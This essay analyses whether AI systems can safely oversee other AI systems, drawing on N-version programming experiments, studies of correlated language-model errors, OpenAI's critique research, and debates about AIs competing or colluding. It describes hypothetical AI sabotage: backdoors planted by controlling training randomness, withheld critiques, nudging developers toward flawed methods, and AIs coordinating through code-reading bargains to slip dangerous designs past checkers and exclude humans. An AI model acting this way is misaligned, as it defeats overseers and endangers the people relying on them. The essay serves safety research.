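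Safeguards against accidents may not stop someone who wants to cause damage. A checksum, a short number computed from a file and stored with it, will reveal nearly any accidental change, but it won't stop a person who alters the file and recalculates the checksum. That requires cryptographic signatures, which come from the study of security and rest on different assumptions. Voting among three computers similarly assumes that one occasionally malfunctions but that none will deliberately produce wrong results. The commenter argued that AI alignment is much more like security than like safety engineering, because people fear that an advanced AI will steer events towards something they don't want. Its failures would then look like "things that should have been impossible when multiplying out the probabilities".

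A fence with a tenth of it missing illustrates the difference. A cow that wanders up to it at random will meet a gap about one time in ten, but a person who wants to get in will walk along it until he finds one. The fence's 90% coverage is therefore a poor guide to how well it will keep out burglars.

For an AI checker, the corresponding figure is its average miss rate. If the AI being checked makes honest mistakes, they occur wherever its own weaknesses lie, and the checker's average miss rate on past mistakes is a fair guide to future ones. An AI that is trying to get something past the checker would choose the cases the checker handles badly, if it could identify them. The relevant miss rate is then the rate on those cases, which might be close to 100%.

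This is a serious objection to multiplying probabilities, but it doesn't show that layers of protection are useless against an opponent. Banks use locks, cameras and guards together, even though burglars are intelligent, because a burglar has to find the gaps and may get caught looking for them. The storage engineer similarly argued that with a large collection of safeguards, the only shared failures left might be those where an AI has guessed what the safeguards are and is deliberately avoiding them. People could then try to detect that kind of planning. How well this works depends on how capable the AI is and how much it knows about its overseers. The commenter who compared alignment to security added that security against extremely powerful opponents is very hard, and that advanced AIs might coordinate even without communicating, which would remove the benefit of having several of them.

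One reader of the thread offered a charitable version of Wentworth's essay that fits all this. In that version, people can build reliable systems from some unreliable parts, such as computers, because they know that certain assumptions hold for those parts. They shouldn't extend the method to Godzilla unless they are very sure that the assumptions hold for him too. Another reader recalled that in the films Mecha-Godzilla had to be built on a Godzilla skeleton, which caused both of them to turn against humanity. The reader guessed that a dangerous AI and the AI meant to protect people from it might also share much of their construction. That guess concerns superintelligent machines, but researchers can measure how often today's programs and AI systems fail together.

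### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Software engineers asked this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, a method proposed in the late 1970s, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method depends on the programs failing independently.

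Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

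Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more should have failed together on about 127 inputs. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

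Every common fault that the researchers found in their first analysis turned up at both universities, so the shared mistakes did not come from one university or one teacher. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of these faults. In one case, students had to use the angle formed by three points to determine whether the points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180. This mistake made one of the affected programs fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In a majority vote among those two programs and a correct one, the correct program would have been outvoted 37 times.

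Knight and Leveson suggested that people may make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Another possibility was that testing removes individual mistakes and leaves the shared ones behind. This second possibility is worrying for AI oversight. If developers use a checker's reports to train an AI, they will gradually remove the mistakes the checker can see. The checker will then seem to get worse at catching the mistakes that remain, even though it hasn't changed.

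Still, the published counts imply that a vote among three of these programs would have helped a good deal. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and one program was responsible for half of all the failures. Averaged over every possible trio, at least two of the three failed together on about 37 inputs, so a vote makes failure about 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, such joint failures would have occurred on only about one input, making failure more than thirty times rarer still.

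The experiment supports both the engineers in Wentworth's comment section and their critics. Combining unreliable programs did produce a more reliable system, but multiplying their failure probabilities would have given a badly wrong estimate of how reliable it was. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs and didn't mean N-version programming should never be used, but they recommended putting off its use in systems where failure could endanger lives. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these supporters had made inaccurate statements about it.

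### The same experiment with coding agents

In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the two studies, coding agents from five companies wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Twenty-one programs failed the acceptance test, and the agents got no chance to fix them. The researchers again tested with a million inputs.

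| Programs | Inputs on which two or more should fail together if failures are independent | Inputs on which two or more did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, in Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| By coding agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| By coding agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| By coding agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' Pascal programs failed together about a third as often as the students' programs did. They did so about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with 10 times for the students' programs, but that doesn't show that AI systems share their mistakes far more than people do. The agents' ratio is higher partly because their programs failed less often in the first place, which makes the expected number of joint failures tiny. Still, using agents from five different companies clearly didn't make their failures independent. The number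 of joint failures was also almost the same in all three languages. The most likely explanation is that the agents misunderstood the same part of the problem regardless of the language they were writing in, although the counts alone can't establish that.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also cites Hatton, who partly replicated the 1986 experiment on a different problem. He too found that the failures weren't independent, but he later showed that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one.

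Neither experiment involved misconduct. The students wanted to pass, and nobody gave the agents a reason to sabotage the interceptor. Each program also solved the problem on its own, without inspecting the others, whereas an AI overseer usually looks at another system's answer and decides whether to accept it.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They excluded questions that either model got right because good models often agree by both being correct. Their data came from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

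On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so when two models were both wrong, random guessing would have made them agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

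These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The calculation with Foo and Bar requires the miss rate, which is how often the checker accepts an answer when the other AI is wrong, but the two are related. Suppose a judge decides whether an answer is right by comparing it with its own, and that out of 100 questions another model got wrong, the judge would also get 40 wrong. If both models picked at random from three wrong answers, the judge would accept about 13 of the mistakes. With 60% agreement, it would accept 24.

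When Kim and colleagues tried this kind of judging, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong. If a weaker AI judged a stronger one this way during training, it would penalise the stronger AI for some of its best answers and teach it to repeat the judge's own errors.

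Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a more careful measure of similarity. They start from how often two models agree, using the probability that each gives to each answer, and then subtract the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

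Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with five options. If they are unrelated, they both give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree 79% of the time, κ is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and the maximum is 1.

The researchers then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects quality, because a good model resembles a good judge. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The largest judge from the Qwen family rated a small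 Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

They also compared 130 models by ability and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Question difficulty explained only a little of this. If the trend continues, the best available checkers for an advanced AI will also be the most likely to miss its mistakes. The study's models are now old (the judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families), and the pattern may not hold unchanged for the agents of 2026. Goel and colleagues also acknowledged that they had shown correlation, not causation, and that multiple-choice tests only partly represent how people use language models.

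In the same study, researchers trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 language tasks. The stronger models improved more when the two had initially been less similar, apparently because the weaker model had some knowledge that the stronger one lacked. Developers therefore have a reason to look for an overseer that differs from the model it oversees, as well as one that is capable.

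This evidence doesn't cover deliberate misconduct, because the models were answering exam questions and had no reason to slip a wrong answer past the judge. Goel and colleagues' results therefore don't show that an AI overseer would miss a misaligned AI's sabotage, and similarity might even help the overseer catch it. When a model makes an honest mistake, a judge with the same gap in its knowledge will miss it too. But an AI that deliberately plants a bug in the pharmacy software has the knowledge to recognise that bug, so an overseer with similar knowledge has a good chance of recognising it as well. The exam results don't show whether the overseer would then report it.

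### Who needs to know the number

Safety engineers face a related difficulty even with ordinary software. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argues that experiments can't justify assuming independent failure when a system has to be extremely reliable, mostly because they would require too many tests. After n tests with no joint failure, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in n. Showing that an AI and its overseer fail together less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 realistic tests, which a company could manage, but showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion. If the AI behaves differently when it recognises a test, no number of tests is enough.

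Engineers in other fields get around this by understanding their machines. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes engineers who know exactly what a machine should do and what conditions it will meet, including people trying to break it, and who have models that connect the behaviour of each part to that of the whole. They usually infer the need for redundancy from those models. An aircraft designer adds a second hydraulic line because he knows how the first can fail and can route the second away from it. Wentworth asked for a theory of that kind before trusting one AI to oversee another, and no one has supplied it.

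But how much developers need to know depends on what they are using the overseer for. Suppose a company keeps its AI away from anything dangerous, has people review its important work, and would be willing to run it that way without an AI overseer. If the company adds an overseer anyway and keeps its other precautions, it doesn't much matter whether the overseer makes failure ten times rarer or 1.11 times rarer. Another company might be willing to run its AI only because an overseer is supposed to make failure ten times rarer. That company needs the figure to be accurate for deliberate misconduct as well as honest mistakes, and it has no good way to check.

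## OpenAI's reply: use only help that people can check

A company doesn't need to know how often its AI fails if it always checks the AI's work before acting on it. Jan Leike built much of his case on this idea, writing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people have to mistrust the AI researcher anyway and should discard any of its work that they "can't rigorously evaluate". This is checkable assistance, meaning AI help that is used only after a person or a mechanical test confirms it.

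Leike didn't mention Wentworth's essay in his two long interviews in 2023 either, but both interviewers raised its main worry. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked how people who don't know how to solve alignment could tell whether an AI's advice about it was any good. Leike agreed with Wiblin's summary of his answer, that assessing a solution can be much easier than coming up with one.

### A researcher without memory or internet access

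The AI researcher only had to speed up alignment work, so Leike thought developers could leave out much of what makes other AIs dangerous.

It wouldn't need an internet connection, contact with many people, or permission to run arbitrary code. It wouldn't have to set its own goals or pursue any goal for long. It wouldn't need lasting memory either, because developers could train it on what it needs to know and supply the rest with each task. Since it could be worse than people at most other things, Leike suggested "some targeted brain damage" as a precaution.

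Restrictions like these make an AI less useful, so a company that sold a chatbot with them would lose customers to its rivals. An AI that only does research inside the company doesn't have to compete for customers, so Leike thought the company could accept a larger alignment tax, which is whatever developers give up to make a system safe.

These limits bear on Wentworth's assumption that the AI could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed. An AI that keeps no memory between tasks can't easily carry out a long plan, and one without internet access can't easily copy itself elsewhere. Leike expected the limits to add to the margin of safety for a while, but he didn't claim that they would hold against a very intelligent system that tried to break out.

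Research projects take months, so it isn't obvious that an AI without long-term goals could do them. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Leike on this. Leike replied that people could divide the research into small tasks, such as writing the code for one experiment or reading a finished paper and suggesting what to try next, and put the results together. Filan pointed out that choosing what to try next requires some grasp of the whole project. Leike said people could describe the larger goal in their request and judge each suggestion right away by asking whether it looked better than anything they would have thought of themselves, so they wouldn't have to train the AI on how the project turned out years later.

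That keeps the AI's task short, but much then depends on whether people can recognise a promising direction. Leike himself wrote in his December post that choosing research priorities was probably the part of his team's work he would least like to entrust to an AI unless he was confident it was aligned.

His safest example was a machine for proving theorems. Someone gives the AI a precise mathematical statement, the AI returns a proof or a counterexample, and a conventional program checks it. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the program rejects the proof. Like the watchdog chip in a phone, the checking program is far simpler than the system it checks. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to, and a lot of alignment research can't be stated as a theorem.

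### Why a bug report is cheap to check

Most AI help is less rigorous than a proof, but some of it is almost as easy to check. Suppose a critique model reports that line 131,402 of the pharmacy program doubles a dose when two particular orders arrive on the same day. A programmer can enter those two orders and look at the result. One failing input is enough to prove that the program has a bug, whereas proving the program correct requires showing that it gives the right dose for every input.

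A wrong critique also takes little time to rule out. Leike told 80,000 Hours that critiques needn't be accurate, because developers can show a rater a batch of them and the rater will throw out the bad ones. If checking one claim takes ten minutes and reading all 200,000 lines takes 1,000 hours, a rater who checks eight claims and finds seven wrong has still found a bug in 80 minutes. The critic would have to make 6,000 claims before checking them took as long as reading the program.

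This works only if the rater can tell which critiques are wrong. A rater who accepts a wrong critique will mark down a good program, and training will then steer the AI away from writing similar programs.

The rule of discarding whatever people can't check is also easier to apply to comments than to programs. The rater can test all eight comments and discard seven, but he still has to approve or reject the program. If he approves it because the critic found nothing else, he is trusting, without checking, that the critic mentioned everything that mattered. Wentworth's argument applies to this decision even when every comment the rater used was true.

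### What happened when raters got help

In 2022 the main evidence that such help worked came from the study by Saunders and colleagues. Raters received a passage, a question about one aspect of it, and a short summary that answered the question. In one example the passage was a story about a king, and the summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom. A good critique was that the story takes place in a video game.

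The raters had to list as many flaws as they could find, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model, with the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it. The model that wrote the critiques also wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, doing the task honestly for some and trying to include a hard-to-detect flaw in others.

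Raters with help listed about 50% more flaws and weren't appreciably slower. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. The raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they might have been accepting whatever the model offered. To find out, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to state the flaw they had planted and to judge whether the raters' other criticisms were valid.

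| | Raters alone | Raters with help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The results on planted flaws are the best evidence for Leike's position. Raters with help found them much more often, and the share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed. But the last two rows imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 per summary to about 0.39. Raters rejected some of the bad critiques but accepted others, so wrong critiques do some harm in practice. Even with help, raters missed 55% of the planted flaws, in texts that take a person about ten minutes to assess.

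Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that the task was easy. The critic had learned from critiques written by the same group of raters it was helping, so it mostly helped them take more care with something they could already do. The experiment couldn't show that AI help lets people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The researchers also had no independent way to establish which summaries were good, and they warned that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

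The researchers found an encouraging trend in which larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. If that continued, a critic could keep up with the system it was criticising. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was a general law, and they didn't know whether it would hold for models trained with reinforcement learning, which they hadn't used.

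### Flaws a model can detect but doesn't mention

A rater can't check a critique that the model never writes, so Saunders and colleagues looked for a way to measure how much a model leaves out. They had trained the same model to write critiques and to label summaries as flawed or not. If the model correctly labels a summary as flawed but can't write a critique that a person accepts, the person is missing information that the model has.

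To compare the two abilities, the researchers had the model write two summaries for the same question, then chose between them in two ways. They either picked the summary that the model's yes-or-no judgement favoured, or had the model criticise both and picked the one whose flaws seemed less serious to a person reading the critiques. The discriminator-critique gap is how much better the summaries chosen by the yes-or-no judgement are than those chosen using the critiques.

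There was such a gap for summaries, and it stayed about the same size as the models grew. A logic puzzle also showed a gap, but the critiques did better than the yes-or-no judgements on addition and reading comprehension.

Leike found the gap on summaries surprisingly small, and his team later struggled to produce a clear example of the problem in simple tasks or in code. But he worried that larger models hadn't closed the gap. Part of it may be harmless. For instance, a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary has a flaw without knowing what it is.

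The measurement still partly answers Wentworth, because it gives developers some information about what the critic leaves out. Suppose they test the critic on 100 pharmacy programs with planted bugs. Its yes-or-no judgement flags 80 of them, but its critiques explain the bug in only 60. In at least 20 cases, the critic had some sign of trouble that its critiques didn't include. Leike told AXRP that a small gap between judgement and critiques would be reassuring even if a copy of the same model were planting the bugs, since the copy would know about them and the critic presumably would too.

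His reasoning assumes that the yes-or-no training brings out whatever the model knows. He thought it should, given enough data, because the training can adjust every part of the model at once and so use knowledge stored anywhere in it. But the gap can't reveal a flaw that the model doesn't recognise. If the model misses the date error between two hospitals in both its yes-or-no judgement and its critique, the gap for that error is zero and patients still get the wrong dose.

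The study also didn't include a hostile model. People wrote the misleading summaries, and the critic had learned to imitate honest human criticism, so its training gave it no incentive to withhold criticism.

### Is judging really easier than doing?

Leike's plan still rested on the 2018 assumption that evaluation is easier than generation, and by December 2022 he had collected examples from many fields. Finding values that make a complicated logical formula true can take a very long time, but checking a proposed answer is quick. Football fans can see who is winning even though they couldn't play at that level. People who could never build a smartphone can still choose a good one. Employing people would make little sense if judging their work didn't take much less time than doing it.

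Most of these examples involve qualities that the judge can see. The rules of football define what counts as winning, and the owner of a phone soon finds out how long the battery lasts. Leike's own counterexample was dietary supplements. Buyers can't tell what is in a pill without expensive laboratory equipment, so shops sell many supplements that don't contain what the label claims. The pharmacy program is more like the supplement than the phone, because it works well when someone tries it and the buyer can't see the fault.

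He gave other exceptions too. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether an encrypted file contains one is very hard.

The example closest to alignment research was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It once had separate committees review the same papers, and the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike estimated that writing such a paper takes over 1,000 hours and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total, so he thought this was impressive agreement for very little effort.

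But committees that reject most papers often agree by chance. If each accepts a quarter of the papers at random, both accept 6.25% and both reject 56.25%, so they agree 62.5% of the time. The real committees' agreement rate was therefore about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. At that acceptance rate, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 54% chance with the other, compared with 25% if the second had chosen at random.

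Leike thought the committees compared well with OpenAI's own raters, who agree 70–80% of the time. But if those raters choose between two answers, they would agree half the time by chance, so 75% agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. By that measure, the raters agreed more than the committees did. Leike also reported 94% agreement on the papers chosen for special presentation. If that figure covers all submissions and each committee chose 3% of them, the committees would agree that often by chance.

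The reviews did contain real information, but less than one would expect from the 77% figure. Two committees can also agree because they share a mistaken belief, and they will then accept the same bad papers, just as the students' programs gave the same wrong answer about the missile. Leike himself limited the claim to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and left open whether such papers advance knowledge.

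He had another argument that doesn't depend on the conference. If people couldn't evaluate alignment research more easily than they could do it, research by humans alone would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution would be unable to convince everyone else. Every company would have to find the solution for itself. This is a good reason to think some evaluation is possible, but it doesn't show how long evaluation takes or how well it works when an author is trying to mislead the reader.

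Review time limits how much an AI researcher can speed up research. By Leike's figures, people who stopped writing papers and only reviewed them could get through about 83 in the time it takes to write one. That is well above the factor of ten by which Wentworth thought people might fall short of solving alignment. But if only one paper in ten is any good, the gain falls to about eightfold. If reviewers have to spend 500 hours on each paper because it might contain sabotage, they get through only two in that time. Leike told AXRP that he hoped for as much as a thousandfold increase in research output, which would leave people about one hour to review each 1,000-hour project, compared with the twelve hours the NeurIPS reviewers spent on each paper.

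### When the work may be sabotage

Leike acknowledged that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He pointed out that Go programs stronger than any human player still have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. He also imagined an AI that writes the code for training another AI and secretly controls the random numbers used in training. The first AI can choose those numbers to plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the new AI misbehave, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will miss it when reading the code. Leike thought deceptive work might still be easier to judge than to produce, but he didn't claim to know.

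Code that people can't safely run is another hard case. Programmers normally test a program by running it, but if it might contain an attack on the computer it runs on, someone has to review it first. Leike conceded that it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some particular way. If the reviewers have to rewrite the program, the AI hasn't saved them any work.

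Leike's answer to some of these cases was to go without the help. Suppose an AI can predict very well how drugs affect the body but can't explain its predictions. It proposes a drug, and trials in people wouldn't reveal side effects that take decades to appear. In a similar case involving code, where the AI relied on a hunch it couldn't support, Leike said the evaluation assistant could point out the missing evidence and people would have to throw the code away, whether the hunch was right or the AI was trying to slip in a bug.

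Checkable assistance is attractive partly because people can apply the rule without knowing what the AI is trying to do, but they also lose good drugs and good code. The rule is much less useful if the AI supplies evidence that looks complete. The random-number code, for example, seems to contain everything a reviewer would ask for, so the reviewer sees no reason to discard it.

Leike also recognised that alignment research is a route to power for an AI, since people will use the research to build later systems. This makes the limits he proposed less protective. An AI without internet access can't copy its code to another computer, but if it persuades its developers to adopt a flawed training method, they will use it to train the next model themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI might nudge people into believing in techniques that don't work, and that some fake scientific research has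 gone undetected for decades.

### How far Leike and Wentworth agree

Leike and Wentworth disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Wentworth exempted AI research assistants from his objection because a human stays in the loop, and Leike also wanted to keep humans in the loop. Leike told 80,000 Hours that it was a mistake to picture people pressing a button and doing whatever the AI told them. He expected his team to look at all the results, publish them, and ask other researchers whether they were any good.

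Leike even made an argument close to Wentworth's. Some people hoped that an AI trained on tasks humans can judge would still behave well on tasks they can't. Leike wrote that developers who relied mainly on this would be "flying blind", because they might not find out that it had stopped working until far too late. He wanted people to keep evaluating AI systems after release, so that a highly capable system would always face some chance of supervision.

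Leike's and Wentworth's positions both allow people to use AI work that they can check themselves, such as a reported bug or a short proof. The positions differ when people need an AI's help to check the work. Leike's rule is to discard what people can't rigorously evaluate, but he counted evaluation with AI help as evaluation. A rater who approves the pharmacy program because his AI critic found no more bugs may believe that he has followed the rule, but by Wentworth's argument he has let the critic decide.

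Leike's remedy was recursive reward modeling, with people judging each helper's work separately so that every verdict ultimately depended on things they had judged themselves. This might work for a program that divides neatly into parts, but Saunders and colleagues warned that some questions don't get easier when people divide them up. Judging a plan for dealing with climate change, for example, might require answering difficult questions about the economy, whose answers might depend on predictions about climate change.

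The number of AI workers is also a problem. Leike told AXRP that if millions of virtual researchers were at work, people couldn't look at everything they did and would miss important bugs. Suppose people check one piece of work in 100, chosen at random. If the AI sabotages 300 pieces, they have about a 95% chance of checking at least one of them. If it sabotages only one, the chance is 1%, and they still have to recognise the sabotage when they check that piece.

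By June 2022, OpenAI already hoped for more than help that people can check. In its announcement of the critiques study, it wrote that in the long run it wanted assistants that people could trust with "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation". People would no longer check each piece of help from such an assistant. If Wentworth's exemption requires a human who understands the work, it covers only the modest version of Leike's plan. When Wiblin asked what would happen with a million AI staff for every human, Leike answered that this was the problem his team was trying to solve.

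Filan suggested that this approach could go wrong even without a hostile AI. If raters reward critiques that only sound good, they will train a critic to write "pseudo-critiques", then use its help to train the next critic to write even more convincing ones. Leike called this an important and valid concern. He proposed measuring it by training a model to deceive people about something harmless and seeing whether the overseers caught it. This test can reveal that an overseer has stopped working, but only for forms of deception that developers have thought of.

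## Whether AIs set against each other would act together

If people can't tell what an AI critic leaves out, they could set a second AI against it and reward whichever one exposes the other's mistakes. A critic that didn't report a bug would then risk losing to a rival that did. One commenter on Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* thought he had overlooked how well this works among people.

### Why weak parties benefit when strong ones compete

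The commenter wrote that shoppers do better with several competing companies than with a monopoly, partly because competitors make an effort to show that their products are better. Politicians with no conscience treat people better when they might lose the next election, and the commenter gave the absence of famines as an example. Small countries are treated better when several superpowers want them as allies. Researchers who sometimes refute one another give the public more truth than an intellectual monopoly would, and several informants with secret information are more reliable than one.

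The shopper doesn't understand the companies' engineering and couldn't force them to do anything, but he has money they both want. A hospital could use the same advantage by asking two AIs for pharmacy software and paying for whichever program better survives the other AI's search for bugs. The hospital would have to check only the bugs the AIs reported.

The same commenter pointed out that splitting a fixed amount of computing power between two AIs does not increase the total amount of dangerous AI. If people hold something the AIs want, the split also lets them use it to help the more helpful AI win, then repeat the contest with its successors.

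Economic theory gives the idea some support. In models where two informed parties with completely opposed interests try to persuade a third, full disclosure is the only equilibrium under certain mathematical conditions. However, competition in these models can also leave the person being persuaded worse off.

Adding rivals may also do less for buyers who can't see quality clearly. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, analysed a market with fixed prices in which the buyer gets only an imperfect signal of each product's quality and chooses the product with the best signal, as long as it passes a threshold. With more sellers, the buyer accepts a weaker signal and fewer sales fall through, but quality stays the same. If this carries over to AI, adding a third and a fourth rival could make the hospital more willing to accept the winning program without making the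 program any safer. Unlike Wolitzky's buyer, the hospital benefits from rivals inspecting each other's work, but it loses that benefit if they agree not to report what they find.

### What people have to offer

Wentworth answered that people would have too little to bargain with. He pictured hundreds of Godzillas running around, with humanity helping the ones it likes best. In the films, people's efforts against Godzilla are mostly ineffective, and they barely affect fights between monsters. Human help might give one monster a tiny advantage, but that monster would have to fight while trying not to step on anyone.

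Suppose human support raises an AI's chance of beating its rival by one percentage point, while taking care not to harm people lowers it by five. Each AI then has a better chance of winning if it ignores people, so competition between them works against people.

Wentworth expected this to happen once AI reached or somewhat exceeded human level. Training such a system would probably cost far more than running it, so its owner could make many cheap copies. He thought the copies would coordinate and learn from one another more easily than people do, and would fairly quickly gain enough of an advantage that human preferences would hardly matter.

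This claim is about later systems. At present, people's support decides the contest outright, because a company chooses which model to run and can switch the other off. Another commenter pointed out that training already works this way, since developers keep the version whose answers people prefer, but added that people could later lose this power. A third commenter said that competition between the powerful can also lead them to exploit the weak more ruthlessly. The outcome depends on whether the weak can choose between the competitors, and this commenter wasn't confident that humanity could choose between competing AIs.

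The shopper's choice matters partly because the law stops companies from taking his money without giving him anything. An AI that could seize the computers it runs on would no longer need to win customers. Wentworth's argument is therefore a strong objection to relying on competition permanently, but a weak one while people can still shut the rivals down. He also said that weak bargaining power was only one of the plan's problems. A plan that depends on rivalry could fail much earlier if the AIs found it worthwhile to cooperate.

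### Bargains between programs

Six days before Wentworth's essay appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that people can't keep playing AIs off against each other once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code.

In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. People have a second AI check the designs, but it secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that the designer's code contains this commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. The two AIs don't need to exchange messages, and the designer doesn't need to know that the checker wants paperclips.

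Yudkowsky also argued that people couldn't join such bargains, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thought the natural outcome in a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity was that the twenty would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

Computer scientists had already worked out how programs can cooperate by reading each other's code. The standard setting is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting. Two players who meet once and follow that reasoning both defect, and each gets 1 when they could have had 2.

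"Program Equilibrium" (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. A player can submit a short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

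This program will defect against a copy of itself that differs only in the name of one variable. Barasz, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and colleagues removed that weakness in "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (2014). Christiano later helped to propose debate. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

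Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. So "if S is provable, then S is true" is itself provable. By Löb's theorem, whenever a statement of that form is provable, S is provable too. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

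If FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could get 3 by defecting. The paper therefore introduces PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against the unconditional cooperator. That defection is close to Yudkowsky's worry about humanity. An AI that reasoned like PrudentBot would have no reason to treat people well if they went on supporting it whatever it did.

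### How far present systems are from this

Programs that cooperate by proof need conditions that today's AI systems don't meet. Each has to see the other's code, but the leading companies generally keep their best models secret, and a model normally can't inspect even its own weights. Each also has to prove something about what the other will do. That is possible for a program of a few lines, but nobody can prove much about how a language model with billions of weights will behave in a new situation. The program that one side reads also has to be the one that later acts, but a developer might retrain its AI in the meantime, so the AI can't easily promise the other side a share of what it later gains.

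Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a perfect proof, since he allowed for AIs that reason about probable versions of each other's code. He wrote that the bargain over staples and paperclips was beyond AIs of human-level intelligence, so the absence of such bargains today isn't evidence against his argument. His claim also implies that developers have some time in which AIs can be useful as checkers but can't yet bargain in this way.

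*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post from the following month, expects advanced AIs to take a hard-to-predict amount of time to adopt something close to a single shared goal, because developers will probably choose designs that put less emphasis on the skills this requires. In the meantime, people might have some bargaining power, which they could use to get some of their own values into the shared goal. The post expresses uncertainty about what the extra time would be worth, and its writer is "quite nervous" because the question is so difficult to analyse.

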